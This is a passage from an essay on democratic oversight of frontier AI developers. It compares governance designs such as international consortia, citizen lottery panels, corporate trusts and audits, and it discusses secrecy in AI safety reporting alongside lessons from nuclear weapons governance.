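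Intelsat's founders also agreed to renegotiate its rules within a few years. The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board. Sharing power doesn't seem to have ruined the engineering, since Intelsat carried the 1969 moon landing to viewers around the world.

A project like this would do well on most of the four questions. Governments would appoint its board and see the work from inside, and a minority of them could block a decision. The danger is that the strongest member would leave. It might gain by keeping a superintelligence for itself, whereas a country that leaves a telephone network loses contact with the people it wanted to talk to. Intelsat also had no way to stop the Soviet Union from staying out and helping to set up a rival system, and China might do the same with AI.

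### Randomly chosen citizens

Dahl argued that experts have no special competence in moral choices, and he wanted ordinary citizens to take a larger part in them. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed panels of about 1,000 people chosen by lottery. Each panel would spend perhaps a year on one issue, holding hearings, commissioning research and consulting specialists before announcing what it thought should happen. He meant the panels to inform legislatures, not replace them.

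A lottery for places on these panels is hard to corrupt, because nobody can campaign for a place or hope for reappointment. But the panels couldn't stop anything, and a government that disliked one panel's advice could decline to convene another. A law could require the government to convene a panel every year and the legislature to vote on its advice.

Panels would suit Tucker's scheme because they could advise the legislature on the choice about values that he won't leave to officials. Once the legislature had set a limit on risk, an agency would enforce it, using embedded evaluators who reported to the agency rather than to the company. Specialists would still make nearly all the technical judgements, except for deciding how much danger everyone else has to accept.

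| Design | Who appoints the checkers | What they can see | Can they stop a decision? | Who can cancel the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | The sitting trustees | Major decisions, with notice of some others | Only through the directors they elect | Founders and employees together |
| OpenAI's foundation | Its own board | The company's safety decisions | Yes, on safety | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree |
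| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators' organisation, with the company's consent | Whatever the company allows | No | The company |
| Rules in a model | The developer | What each request reveals | Yes, by refusing to help | The developer, by retraining |
| Audits and shared access | The law, or the company if there is no law | Weights, data and records, if the law requires it | Only with a regulator behind them | The company, unless a law prevents it |
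| Intelsat-style project | Member governments | The project from inside | Yes, with enough votes | A dominant member, by leaving |
| Citizen panels | A lottery | What officials and witnesses show them | No | The legislature |

### What the public may not see

All of these checks depend on information, and some of the information about AI is dangerous to publish.

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

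That is a reasonable worry, since a list of the uses of AI that save researchers the most time would help a rival. But it meant that Anthropic decided what the public could read about the company. A legislator reading the assessment can see METR's conclusion but has to take much of the support for it on trust. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Outsiders can't tell whether METR had anything to do with this.

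It would be better if someone else decided what to redact. When people sue the American government for documents, a judge can read the disputed pages in private and order officials to release whatever they had no lawful reason to withhold. A regulator could do the same with safety reports. In the meantime, evaluators can say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion and whether they think each redaction was justified.

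The cryptography findings of late 2026 are a harder case. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the National Security Agency asked them to pause and to leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. They maintain that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

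The agency has the skill to check that claim, but it has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and unrepaired software flaws make spying easier. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years. Somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting that flaw, and the 2017 WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other targets.

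The American government has a procedure in which several agencies decide together whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. All of them belong to the executive branch, and the banks, hospitals and foreign governments that rely on the same software have no vote. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy allows only limited time for repairs, and somebody independent should check that they are being made.

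Outsiders can check some claims without learning the secret behind them. A company that says it can break a code can show this by deciphering a message that a sceptic has encrypted, without explaining how. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent, extend this idea to many mathematical statements. But nobody has found a way to express "this model is safe" as such a statement, so people still have to look at the evidence.

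Anyone overseeing a small group that works in secret needs access to its secrets and must answer to someone outside the group. Legislators with access to classified material are the usual choice, but access isn't enough. In 2003, after the Bush administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret surveillance programme, he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. A committee overseeing AI would need its own technical staff with the same clearance, and the right to bring in outside testers.

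Randomly chosen citizens could see secrets too, but probably only in small numbers, and a small panel can miss a minority view. If 10 per cent of the public held a view, a random panel of 12 would have about a 28 per cent chance (0.9 to the twelfth power) of including nobody who held it. A panel of 100 would almost certainly include someone who did, but it would also be much more likely to leak.

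### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running case of a few people managing a catastrophic danger in secret. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren asks which conflicts between nuclear weapons and democracy come from the weapons themselves and which from choices states have made.

She thinks states could avoid leaving the decision to one person. The usual reason for doing so is that enemy missiles might land within minutes, but such speed matters only for retaliation, and only to a state that wants to be certain of retaliating at once. An American estimate from 1985 allowed two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which would have been long enough to consult some legislators. India plans to delay retaliation until it has had time to reassemble its leadership.

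Much of the secrecy is avoidable too. States have good reasons to hide weapon designs and weak points, but nobody can say how much secrecy is enough, so it spreads. American officials denied nuclear accidents and greatly understated costs. US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public. Van Buuren accepts that a democracy may keep secrets if it says openly what kinds of information it is hiding and why, lets people debate this, and eventually publishes the details.

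Other conflicts seem inherent, in her view. In a conventional war, people can refuse to enlist or to work in the factories. A nuclear war needs only a few people to carry it out, could be over before anyone could object, and might destroy the courts and parliaments that would hold the leaders to account. It would also kill people who never had a vote. Van Buuren notes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that if every American and every Russian voted on a nuclear war, only about 6 per cent of humanity would have had a say.

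Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, goes further and says a country has to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy. In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, she argues that nuclear weapons damage the rest of government too. Once a president could destroy another country without soldiers or a vote in Congress, she says, Congress lost its most serious duty and became diminished and dysfunctional. She counts nine occasions from Eisenhower to Nixon when presidents considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war, and says the public knew of only one at the time.

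The nine occasions are good evidence about secrecy, but her larger claim is harder to accept. Van Buuren thinks nuclear-armed democracies can still decide other matters democratically, and some of these are matters of war. In 2013 the House of Commons voted against military action in Syria, and the government of nuclear-armed Britain gave up its plan to join the strikes.

Most of the conflicts that van Buuren considers inherent would also apply to advanced AI, since it could harm people who had no say and replace those who might refuse to take part. But the argument from speed is much weaker for AI. A frontier training run lasts weeks or months, so the decision to start one is closer to a first strike than to retaliation, and there is time to ask a regulator. There may be no time to ask when defending a network against a fast attack, but people can agree on the rules for that beforehand.

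AI companies also have no need to bluff. Governments hide whether they would use nuclear weapons because they think deterrence depends on it, but keeping people from knowing whether a company would release a dangerous model makes nobody safer. Companies have good reason to hide a narrower set of things, such as model weights, methods of attack and shortcuts in research. Scarry suggests that presidents report each year how many times they considered using nuclear weapons. Frontier developers could report how many times their executives overruled a safety team without helping anybody build a model.
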